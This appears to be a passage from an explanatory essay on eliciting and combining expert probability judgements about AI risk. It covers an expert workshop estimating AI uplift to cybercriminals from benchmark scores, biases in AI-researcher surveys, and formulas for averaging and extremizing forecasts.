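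The choice of curve can change the probabilities of extreme outcomes a lot. The lognormal curve gives a 12% chance of more than 100 incidents. An ordinary bell curve fitted to the same three answers gives about 5%, but it also gives a 10% chance of a negative number of incidents, which is impossible. The expert never gave a probability for more than 100 incidents, so the difference between 12% and 5% comes entirely from the analyst's choice of curve.

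Experts could give points further out than quartiles. In Cooke's method, they usually give the values they think the truth has a 5% and a 95% chance of falling below. O'Hagan doubts that people can judge these. He asked people on a training course to plan a taxi journey to Heathrow Airport. Some first gave a time they were 95% confident of beating, and others a time they were almost sure of beating. The answers averaged about 90 minutes in both groups, as if the two requests meant the same thing. He notes that this was one small sample, but the result supports asking for quartiles.

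IDEA experts give a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess and their confidence that the truth lies in the range. The analyst then rescales the ranges so that people can compare them. If an expert is 60% sure of a range from 20 to 100, with a best guess of 40, the 80% range is:

lower end = 40 − (40 − 20) × 80/60 ≈ 13

upper end = 40 + (100 − 40) × 80/60 = 120

The rescaling is a rough aid to discussion, and experts can correct it in the second round. A bigger problem is that standard IDEA does not define "best guess". On the lognormal curve above, the most likely value is about 23, the median is 41 and the mean is 55. An expert who says "40" might intend any of these, and each would give a different curve. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which uses IDEA, treats the best guess as the most likely value.

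Some well-known AI forecasts also use curve fitting. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, fitted a curve to each person's few answers about timing and then averaged the curves. The published graphs give a probability for every year, which no respondent did.

### A workshop on AI and cybercrime

Developers test AI systems with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. A benchmark score shows what a system can do but not how much damage it might cause. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) used the IDEA protocol to link benchmark scores to possible damage.

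The workshop's organisers took one step from a larger scenario in which a cybercrime group attacks a big American company. In this step, the group tries to create and use malicious software. Professional forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%, and the organisers gave the experts this figure. The experts then estimated the chance of success if the group had a language model, given that a particular task was the hardest the model could solve.

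The five tasks came from Cybench, a benchmark of computer-security puzzles. Difficulty is measured by how long the fastest human team needed, which ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours for the chosen tasks. Experts had 15 minutes for each task: seven and a half to read about it and answer, five to discuss and two and a half to revise. The workshop was held online and took two hours.

Murray and colleagues invited 20 specialists in cybersecurity and AI from research, industry and government, and 11 accepted. Two could not attend and two left after the first hour, so seven answered every question. The organisers later excluded two people who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The published data therefore include seven people, five of whom answered every question. One named participant, Pierre-François Gimenez, is also an author of the paper.

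The experts worked in two separate groups. These are the average estimates, calculated from the published answers, before and after discussion:

| Fastest human time | Group A | Group B | Both groups, after | Range, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30% → 28% | 42% → 27% | 28% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 43% → 42% | 27% → 28% | 36% | 27–45% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40% → 39% | 30% → 30% | 35% | 30–45% |
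| 4 hours 4 minutes | 52% → 58% | 34% → 33% | 48% | 33–60% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70% → 72% | 38% → 38% | 58% | 38–75% |

Murray and colleagues concluded that 2024 models such as OpenAI's o1, which reliably solved tasks of up to about half an hour, raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. A model that could solve nearly all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The lower estimate is now out of date, so the higher one matters more, but it is also the one the experts disagreed about most.

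Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a great deal. Group B thought the puzzles were too tidy, because real operations involve many connected problems and few people know how to use a model well in them. The groups disagreed about what a benchmark score means, so more puzzles of the same kind would not resolve the disagreement. Murray and colleagues recommend more direct evidence, such as uplift studies, which compare how people perform with and without AI help.

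After discussion, the experts revised 19 of their 29 estimates, but only four by more than five percentage points. The largest change, from 75% to 30% on the easiest task, may have corrected a misreading. On the four-hour task, discussion narrowed the range of Group A's answers from 40–60% to 55–60%, but widened the gap between the two groups' averages from 18 percentage points to 25. If the organisers had run only Group A, they might have taken its agreement as a sign of reliability.

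It is hard to tell how much of the gap the discussions caused. The groups already differed by 16 points in their first answers on the second task, after only one discussion, so the gap may come from who was in each group. But a Group B expert wrote on the last task that the discussion had shifted their attention from whether a puzzle was hard to whether it resembled a real network. From the third task on, Group B's average includes only two people.

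Other features of the workshop could have affected the estimates. The tasks came in order of difficulty, and some participants felt pushed to raise their number each time. The experts gave single percentages without ranges, so the data do not show how unsure each person was. They also made different assumptions about how good the target's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve a task once or every time. In the later *Methodology*, members of the same team defined "can solve" as succeeding more than nine times out of ten, and asked for ranges. The experts completed both rounds of estimates in their own time rather than in a single two-hour workshop session, and one risk model could take them up to a month of part-time work. Researchers have since put Murray's questions to language models as well.

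### Evidence that structure helps

The best-supported finding is that a group's average judgement is usually more accurate than an individual's. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) found that pooled judgements almost always outperformed individual ones, and that feedback and revision improved them further. IDEA's developers also tested the protocol in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011, and report that adding discussion to standard Delphi made the answers more accurate.

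These results are good evidence for asking several people and letting them revise their answers. They are less useful for judging whether a structured procedure beats an ordinary committee, because they compare groups with individuals, second answers with first ones, or one structured procedure with another. Much of the evidence also comes from people who developed the procedures they were testing. O'Hagan, a developer himself, says it is not possible to tell which of the leading procedures is most accurate. He also says that much of the psychological research covers only a small part of an elicitation and uses non-experts, often students. The studies of Cooke's method come closest to testing a whole procedure, but they check predictions on the test questions, not on the questions the experts were hired to answer.

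The evidence is even thinner for AI risk. *Methodology* tested its review process by falsifying three of 12 probabilities and the reasons for them, then sending all 12 to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three false probabilities, which the paper took as a sign that the process worked. But he was the only reviewer, he knew that some values might be false, and two of his objections were mild. He suggested 60% for a most likely value that had been raised from 50% to 85%, and said only that the estimates felt a little high when another had been raised from 70% to 90%.

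According to O'Hagan, a proper comparison of procedures would need many genuine experts, assigned at random to different procedures, answering many questions in their own field whose answers later become known. Researchers have generally considered this impractical. It would be easier in AI than in most subjects, at least for short-term questions, because new systems produce new benchmark scores every few months.

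## Errors in expert answers

A careful procedure reduces the errors in experts' answers but doesn't remove them, and several of the remaining errors bias the answers in a known direction. Psychologists have measured some of these errors with quiz questions whose answers they could check. For AI, most of the evidence comes from asking nearly the same question in two different ways, or asking two different groups, and comparing the answers.

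### Ranges that are too narrow

Experts are overconfident when the truth falls outside their ranges more often than they said it would. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa measured this at Harvard in the late 1960s and described it in *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors*. Their students gave ranges for unfamiliar quantities and were supposed to be 98% sure of each one. About 20 of the 1,000 ranges should have missed the true value, but 426 did. Showing the students their results roughly halved the misses in the next round, but the rate was still far above 2%.

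A common explanation for ranges that are too narrow is that people start from a best guess and move outwards, stopping at the first values that seem a little odd. They also think of reasons for their guess more easily than reasons against it. In SHELF, the expert imagines a report that the value is just outside the range and has to explain how that could have happened, which works against both habits. Practice questions also help. If an expert's 80% ranges contain the right answer to these questions only half the time, an analyst can treat the expert's other 80% ranges as 50% ranges.

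Analysts usually need outcomes to detect overconfidence, but extreme disagreement can reveal it earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question was when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found that one large group of researchers had probabilities near zero of this happening by 2080 and by 2100, while another had probabilities near 100%. Whatever happens, many of them will have been almost certain of the wrong answer.

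Some of that certainty comes from the curves the analysts fitted to the answers. Each respondent gave only three points, and the fitted curve could miss one badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the curve put it at 99.98%. Many of the raw answers were also certain. More than a quarter of respondents asked about retail salespeople gave a 100% chance that machines could do the job in 2073. The survey takes about 15 minutes, which leaves little time to train respondents or test their limits.

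### Numbers already in view

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in *Judgment under Uncertainty* in 1974. They spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. People seem to start from the number and adjust too little, and the number may also bring to mind facts that fit it.

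Anchoring is harder to spot in AI elicitations because the numbers experts see are usually relevant to the question. In the workshop on AI and cybercrime, the experts had seen a baseline of 25%, and their final estimates for a model that could solve only the easiest task averaged 28%. Such a model may help very little, or the experts may have stayed close to the baseline because they had seen it. The organisers could have tested these explanations by giving some experts a different baseline, or none.

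The survey of AI researchers may also have anchored its respondents. AI Impacts runs the survey, and its October 2025 *FAQ* notes that the 2023 invitation linked to the 2016 results, whose abstract is about predicted dates. Anyone who followed the link could read earlier respondents' forecasts before giving their own.

Withholding data until experts have given their first answers, as IDEA's developers recommend, guards against anchoring. Organisers can also withhold an AI model's estimates until then. If a question needs a baseline to make sense, they can at least give different experts different baselines and measure how much the answers change.

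### Detailed stories and long chains

Detail makes a scenario seem more plausible, although each added condition can only lower its probability. The conjunction error is judging a detailed description to be more likely than one of its parts. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports this error among professional forecasters at a 1982 congress. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both such a suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland, and their average was 0.47%. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

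AI scenarios often have many more than two parts. Suppose a scenario needs six things to happen, and each has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all six is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26

A reader who finds every step of a scenario likely can easily conclude that the whole scenario is likely, even when its probability is only about one in four. Tversky and Kahneman found that far fewer people made the error when they thought about numbers of people rather than percentages. An organiser can therefore ask an expert to imagine 100 futures and say how many meet the first condition, how many of those also meet the second, and so on.

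Multiplication can also mislead in the other direction. In August 2015 the American election analyst Nate Silver, in *Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom*, listed six stages that Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance of surviving each stage gives him about a 2% chance overall. Trump won the nomination, which doesn't prove that 2% was wrong. But a candidate's chance of surviving the next stage should rise with each stage survived, just as an attacker's chances rise after getting into a network. If the chances at the six stages are 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 90%, the product is about 14%.

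In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six steps to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070. His first probabilities were 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which give about 5%. He later raised the estimate to more than 10%. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five probabilities would raise the result to 12%, and few people can tell whether their confidence in something so abstract is 40% or 50%.

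The number of steps can also change the estimate. Someone who would give a single step an 80% chance might split it into three, cautiously give each part 80%, and end up at 51%. To stay at 80% overall, they would have to give each part about 93%. A long chain also covers only one of possibly several routes to the outcome.

I would expect neither error to survive a comparison of two estimates, one for the whole outcome and one built from its steps.

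An organiser can ask the expert for both a direct estimate of an outcome and one multiplied from the probabilities of its steps, then have the expert explain any gap. Splitting the opposite outcome into steps also helps. Avoiding a catastrophe may also require six things to go right, and multiplying their probabilities would make safety look improbable too.

### Who is invited and who replies

The choice of panel can shift a forecast. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) discusses a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. Only 29 of its 170 respondents came from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors, and researchers working on AGI were the most eager to reply. People who choose to work on AGI may well expect it sooner than their colleagues do.

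Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 for *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). The conference someone attended had a statistically significant effect on every forecast. People at the conference on human-level AI expected faster progress and were less uncertain about it.

A more recent contrast is larger but harder to interpret. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives 2030 as the median date for human-level AI among people who took its previous forecasting survey, compared with 2047 from Grace and colleagues. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the forecasting survey's typical respondent as a junior AI professional with views common among people who work on AI safety. But that survey also took place later, and its definition covered only cognitive tasks, while the 2047 figure includes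 physical ones. The 17-year gap may therefore reflect these two differences as well as the choice of respondents.

Even when the invitation list is good, a survey can be biased by who replies. In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and paid respondents about $50. Around 15% took part. AI Impacts then compared respondents with non-respondents and found that women were about two-thirds as likely as the average invitee to reply. The women who did reply expected less extreme outcomes. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to reply, but those who did expected human-level AI sooner and saw more risk. The underrepresentation of these two groups therefore biases the results in different directions.

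The survey's best-known finding is that the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. AI Impacts argues that this result did not arise because worried researchers were more likely to reply, since respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, but the exact figure still depends on who replied. On one version of the question, 58% of respondents gave 5% or more. If fewer than about 49% of the people who didn't reply would have done the same, the median for everyone invited is below 5%. A difference of ten percentage points between those who replied and those who didn't would not be unusual, and it would not change the broader finding that many AI researchers take the risk seriously.

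### What experts stand to gain

Experts can also benefit from what they predict. Employees of AI companies may own shares whose value depends on rapid progress, and researchers who study AI risks may attract more funding when the risks look large. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of employees of the AI company Anthropic and 39% of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

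Self-interest is only one possible cause of that gap. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and once there they see more of what the systems can do. Of the employees, 59% said AI cut the time needed for suitable tasks to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concluded that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic about the previous 18 months, while most other groups had expected too little progress. Lowering every forecast from people with a stake in AI would have made those forecasts less accurate in that period.

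The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks more than 300 experts for forecasts about AI through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It compared forecasts from the first three rounds between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists, two groups at a time. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. But only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for one of five leading AI companies, so the results provide little evidence about the people with the most to gain.

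An organiser can ask experts to declare their interests, then calculate the result with and without the experts who declared any. If the result hardly changes, the interests matter less. Sarma and colleagues go further and recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. This protects the choice of questions as well as the answers, although some of the best-informed people will still work for those organisations.

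### Every task and every occupation

Grace and colleagues asked about human-level AI in two ways. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

In the 2023 survey, AI researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that all tasks could be automated by 2047, but did not give the same chance for all occupations until 2116. The two dates should be close, since occupations consist largely of tasks. The gap was 75 years in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023, so it is not an accident of one sample. Both dates are where the average of the curves fitted to the researchers' answers crosses 50%, though many accounts call them medians of the answers.

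Grace and colleagues do not know why answers about tasks and occupations differ. The questions differed in more than that one word. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. This probably made difficult cases easier to think of. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also think an occupation involves more than its tasks.

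The survey also varied what respondents had to supply. Half of them received probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and gave the number of years until each. The other half received numbers of years and gave probabilities. The median raw answers, which Adamczewski lists, show how much this mattered:

| What the respondent supplied | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 years | 70 years |
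| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within the longest period offered | 50% (40 years) | 10% (50 years) |

For tasks, the typical respondent asked for a date gave a 50% chance within 20 years, while the typical respondent asked for a probability gave only a 30% chance within the same period. In the combined curves, the chance reached 50% after 17 years with the first format and 34 years with the second. This may be because asking for a date encourages people to picture the event happening, while asking for a probability lets them start from the thought that it may not.

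Small changes in how the forecast AI is defined can matter just as much. In the 2018 conference survey, the median forecast was a 50% chance of AI that could automate 90% of human tasks within 25 years, and 99% within 50 years.

Asking the question in several ways reveals that experts' answers are inconsistent, but does not resolve the inconsistency. Adamczewski merges the answers about tasks and occupations into one estimate, which reaches 50% in 2073, but recommends reporting a range instead, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. The range conveys more of the uncertainty than a single year does, but it still combines two sets of answers that contradict each other. Adamczewski also found that other writers had reported the date for tasks far more often than the date for occupations, so many readers have seen only the date for tasks, which is earlier.

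All these dates record opinion in the autumn of 2023. The date for tasks was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, and it has probably changed again. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but Sarma and colleagues were still using the 2023 round in early 2026. Some forecasters outside the survey have changed their forecasts a lot. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development.

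### Percentages and odds

Wording is also a problem in questions about extinction. Grace and colleagues asked three versions, which gave medians of 5% or 10%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that such framing promotes alarm. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that instead asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most, and reports "a very different story".

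The two surveys are easier to reconcile than this suggests, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something more likely. Even in the survey by Grace and colleagues, the most widely shared concern was the spread of false information, which 86% of respondents thought deserved substantial or extreme concern. People answer an open question with what comes to mind first, which is different from estimating how likely a named event is.

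The number format may matter even more for very unlikely events. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute published an experiment that asked college graduates how likely human extinction was by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered with a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of some rare events. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post from November 2025, cites these results.

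A percentage scale makes 1%, 5% and 10% easy to write and one in a million awkward. The other version made tiny probabilities easy to write, but it also gave examples, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. People may have learned from those examples what small probabilities look like, or they may have anchored on them. Because the format and the examples changed together, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

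AI Impacts doubts that the experiment undermines its own survey. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million and wants to enter a whole percentage would naturally choose 0% or 1%, so it is unclear why they would enter 5%. Respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI also gave probabilities similar to or slightly higher than those of other respondents. If 5% were a careless way of writing a tiny number, more thought should have lowered it. These points make it less likely that AI researchers were confused in the same way as the public might have been, but they don't establish that 5% is accurate.

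Scoring will not settle the matter either. If extinction does not happen, a forecast of 5% gets a Brier penalty of only 0.0025, and a forecast of 1 in 15 million gets almost zero. But the difference between the two forecasts is enormous when deciding how much to spend on prevention. An organiser can show each expert their answer in both formats, alongside a few more likely and less likely events of known frequency, and ask which they would stand by.

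### A share of the panel

LEAP had a different wording problem. It gave experts descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would, at that time, choose each one as the best match. The average answers were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress. The institute first reported these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios.

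The forum post began with another complaint, that the slow scenario already assumed too much progress because it had AI handling about half of freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. The post also objected that there was no option for stagnation and that the descriptions could anchor respondents to a fast pace. One of the report's authors, replying in a personal capacity, said that "best matching" covered futures slower than the slow scenario, that other questions covered a wider range, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true. The reply addresses how to classify a stagnant future but doesn't rule out anchoring. Measuring that would require a second version of the question with different scenarios.

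The author agreed that the results needed the words "best matching", but still defended calling them probabilities. A vote in 2030 would give a definite outcome, which let the institute reward accurate answers. The critic pointed out that an expected share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

Two invented experts show the difference. The first is sure that most panellists will choose moderate progress and that 23% will choose rapid. The second thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose rapid and a 77% chance that nobody will. The second expert's average expected share is:

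0.23 × 100% + 0.77 × 0% = 23%

Two experts can both answer 23% even if the first gives rapid progress almost no chance of winning the vote and the second gives it a 23% chance. If the second expert reports the most likely share of the vote instead of the average, the answer is 0%. The panel's figures don't show which of these beliefs an expert holds.

By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected both its report and its public announcement, after another forum writer, titotal, had argued the same point. In the new text, the average expert predicts that 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. This describes the answers accurately, but the experts' own probability of rapid progress is still unknown because the institute did not ask for it.

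## Combining the answers of several experts

Experts usually still disagree after a careful elicitation, but whoever commissioned it often wants one number. Pooling combines their probabilities into one using a stated formula. The choice of formula hardly matters when the experts roughly agree, but it can matter for the long-run risks of AI, where their answers can differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

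### Three averages

Suppose three experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 1%, 10% and 50%. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the *n* answers divided by *n*:

(*p₁* + *p₂* + … + *pₙ*)/*n* = (1% + 10% + 50%)/3 ≈ 20.3%

The median is the middle answer, 10%.

The third average uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, or *p*/(1 − *p*). The experts' odds are 1/99, 1/9 and 1. The geometric mean multiplies the *n* odds and takes the *n*th root:

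pooled odds = (1/99 × 1/9 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.104

pooled probability = 0.104/(1 + 0.104) ≈ 9.4%

Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result, so forecasters often call this "averaging log odds".

The three averages respond very differently when one expert changes their answer:

| Experts' answers | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 50% | 20.3% | 10% | 9.4% |
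| 0.01%, 10%, 50% | 20.0% | 10% | 2.2% |
| 1%, 10%, 90% | 33.7% | 10% | 17.8% |

When the lowest answer falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the arithmetic mean barely moves and the geometric mean drops by three quarters. The larger drop is better if the expert has strong evidence against a catastrophe, but worse if they typed a tiny number carelessly. A single answer of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other experts answer. The median protects against a single bad answer, but it also discards good evidence that only one expert has.

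The forum essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a case where the arithmetic mean is exactly right. One expert has taken all the evidence into account, the others add nothing, and nobody can tell which expert is the good one, so each answer is equally likely to be the one to trust. A reader replied with a case where the arithmetic mean goes badly wrong. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the tickets a bargain, while the geometric mean of the odds is about 1 in 20 million.

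The essay's main objection to the geometric mean is that the pooled probabilities may not add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The answers are symmetrical, so each outcome should get a third, as it does with the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of the odds gives each outcome about 32.5%, so the total is less than 100%. An analyst can rescale the three figures, but then the probability of the first outcome depends on whether anybody asked about the other two. This is awkward for a set of scenarios whose probabilities must add up to 100%.

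The arithmetic mean has a different inconsistency. Suppose the original three experts learn something that doubles each of their odds. The geometric mean becomes 17.2% whether the analyst pools the answers before or after this update. The arithmetic mean is 28.9% if the experts update first, but 33.8% if the analyst pools first and then doubles the pooled odds.

Neither rule has every desirable property, so several forecasters who replied to the essay wanted to choose between them by testing. On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions at Metaculus, the average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.138 for the arithmetic mean, 0.134 for the median and 0.130 for the geometric mean of odds. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved all three scores by more than switching between the rules did. The scores favour the geometric mean for ordinary forecasting questions. They are weaker evidence for questions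 about very unlikely disasters, because Brier scores hardly distinguish between a forecast of 1% and one of 0.01%.

### A dispute over AI risk

The FTX Foundation's Future Fund once offered prizes for essays that could change its estimates of AI risk. One entrant combined survey answers about the separate steps towards a catastrophe into many artificial forecasts. The risk from an out-of-control AI was below 1% in about a third of these forecasts and above 35% in 7.6% of them. The entrant summarised them by the geometric mean of the odds, which was 1.6%. The arithmetic mean was 9.65%.

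A foundation employee, commenting as a private reader, pointed out that 9.65% was roughly what the fund already believed. Its own estimates implied a risk of about 3% by 2043 and 9% by 2100. Whether the essay challenged or supported the fund's view therefore depended on which average was used. A government that acts on any risk above 5% would face the same problem, because a formula that few ministers would ever see would determine whether the survey answers justified action.

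The employee accepted the geometric mean for pooling experts' forecasts, but not for choosing a bet when several levels of risk are possible. An invented example shows why. A fair coin decides whether a £15 lottery ticket has a 2% or a 40% chance of winning £100. Someone who bought thousands of these tickets would win on about 21% of them, which is the arithmetic mean, so each ticket is worth £21 and is a good buy. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 10.4%, which would value the ticket at £10.40 and make it look like a bad buy.

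This argument holds for the lottery, where the coin gives each level of risk a known chance. The artificial forecasts are harder to interpret because they mix one respondent's opinion about one step with another's about the next. The share of forecasts above 35% is the chance of living in such a dangerous world only if each mixture is equally likely to be correct. The entrant replied that the spread mattered more than the dispute over averages, since some safety projects are valuable only if the risk is high. A funder who sees the spread can take that into account, but still needs to estimate how likely the high-risk worlds are.

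### Pushing the result towards 0 or 1

All three averages lie between the lowest and highest answers, but the right answer is sometimes outside that range. If several people each give an event a 60% chance for different reasons, someone who knew all their reasons could be much more confident than 60%. Forecasters therefore sometimes extremize a pooled probability, which means moving it closer to 0 or 1.

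Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use this formula:

*t*(*p*) = *pᵃ*/(*pᵃ* + (1 − *p*)*ᵃ*)

Here *p* is the pooled probability, and an exponent *a* above 1 pushes it away from 50%. With *a* = 2.5, a pooled 60% becomes 73% and a pooled 20.3% becomes 3.2%.

One reason for the correction is that errors near the ends of the scale are lopsided. If the best available estimate is 95%, an expert can overshoot by at most five percentage points but can undershoot by far more, so the arithmetic mean tends to be too close to 50%. The median largely avoids this problem, but the second reason applies to it too. Sensible forecasters moderate their answers because they know they lack some of the evidence. The group has more of the evidence than any one member, so its combined answer should be less moderate.

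Baron and colleagues tested the formula on 80 two-option questions from a forecasting tournament about world events. For people who rated themselves as more expert on a question, the best exponent for the arithmetic mean was 2.43, which cut the average Brier score from 0.187 to 0.148. For the less expert half, it was 3.08, which cut the score from 0.196 to 0.139. The more expert forecasters needed less correction, presumably because they already had more of the available evidence. Baron and colleagues fitted the exponents to these same questions, so the gains would probably be smaller on new ones. They have also found cases where the best exponent was below 1, meaning the original forecasts were too extreme.

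How far to push the average towards 0% or 100% depends on how much information the experts share. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) works this out for several simple models. In one of them, a process has an unknown success rate, and the experts initially consider every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. Two experts each watch two trials, and both trials succeed. By the standard rule for this case, each expert gives the next trial a (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 75% chance of success. If they watched different trials, the pair has seen four successes, and the right pooled answer is (4 + 1)/(4 + 2) ≈ 83%. If they watched the same two trials, the right answer is still 75%. The analyst hears "75%" twice in both cases, and cannot tell from the numbers alone which pooled answer is right.

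AI researchers have often read the same papers and studied the same benchmark results, so their forecasts are probably closer to the second case. This is a reason to extremize them much less than the tournament exponents suggest, or not at all. The AI experts in one survey also gave many answers at or near 0% and 100%, which doesn't suggest excessive caution.

The push can also be in the wrong direction. Baron and colleagues push the average away from 50%, but *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) argues for pushing it away from the base rate. If it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have found signs of rain. Combining their evidence should raise the forecast above 30%, but the formula above would lower it.

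Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, calculate how well such rules do in the worst case. They compare each rule with an ideal forecaster who knows everything the experts know. Following one of three experts at random guarantees at least 33% of the improvement over the base rate that the ideal forecaster would achieve. Averaging the three guarantees 52%, and moving the average further from a known base rate guarantees about 60%. The best fixed factor for moving it approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of experts grows:

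pooled value = base rate + 1.73 × (average − base rate)

These guarantees require each additional expert's information to add less than the previous expert's, in a sense that Neyman and Roughgarden define. The condition fails if, for example, two experts each hold half of a secret code. Neither can say anything useful alone, and no average of their answers will reveal what they know together.

For AI catastrophe, the bigger obstacle is the base rate, which nobody can estimate by counting past cases. If a large panel's average is 20%, the rule raises it to about 34% with a base rate of 1%, but lowers it to about 13% with a base rate of 30%. An analyst who extremizes such a forecast therefore has to choose a base rate, and that choice largely determines the result.

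### How many independent experts a panel is worth

Averaging improves accuracy because some people's errors are too high and others' are too low, and they partly cancel. Errors that everyone shares do not cancel. If *n* experts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation *r*, the number of independent experts who would do as well is:

effective number = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

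The formula comes from the variance of an average, which is the usual measure of its random error. If each expert's error has variance *σ²*, the average of *n* independent experts has variance *σ²*/*n*. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. Ten experts whose errors correlate at 0.5 are therefore worth:

10/(1 + 9 × 0.5) = 10/5.5 ≈ 1.8

If the correlation *r* between experts' errors is 0.5, ten experts count as fewer than two independent ones. When a single expert's typical error is 20 percentage points, averaging ten independent experts reduces it to about 6, but averaging ten with this correlation reduces it only to about 15. Adding 90 similar experts raises the effective number only to 1.98, and it cannot exceed 1/*r* = 2 however large the panel. If the correlation is 0.1, ten experts count as 5.3 independent ones. An organiser usually gains more from a few experts with different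 training and sources than from a larger number of similar ones. The formula also applies when some of the judges are AI models, whose errors can be correlated too.

The correlation *r* has to be between the experts' errors, not their answers, because two excellent forecasters will give similar answers when both are close to the truth. Telling this apart from a shared mistake requires questions with known outcomes, so nobody can measure *r* directly for forecasts about 2100. An analyst can measure it on short-term questions and assume the same value applies to long-term ones, or try several values and report how the uncertainty changes.

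### Weighting experts by test results

Equal weights treat the best and the worst expert alike. Cooke's method uses the experts' answers to its test questions to give them different weights:

weight = calibration score × information score, if the calibration score reaches the cutoff

weight = 0, if it does not

The analyst then divides each weight by the total so that the weights add up to 1. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities were accurate would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. The information score is higher when the expert's distributions are narrower than a vague background distribution that the analyst chooses.

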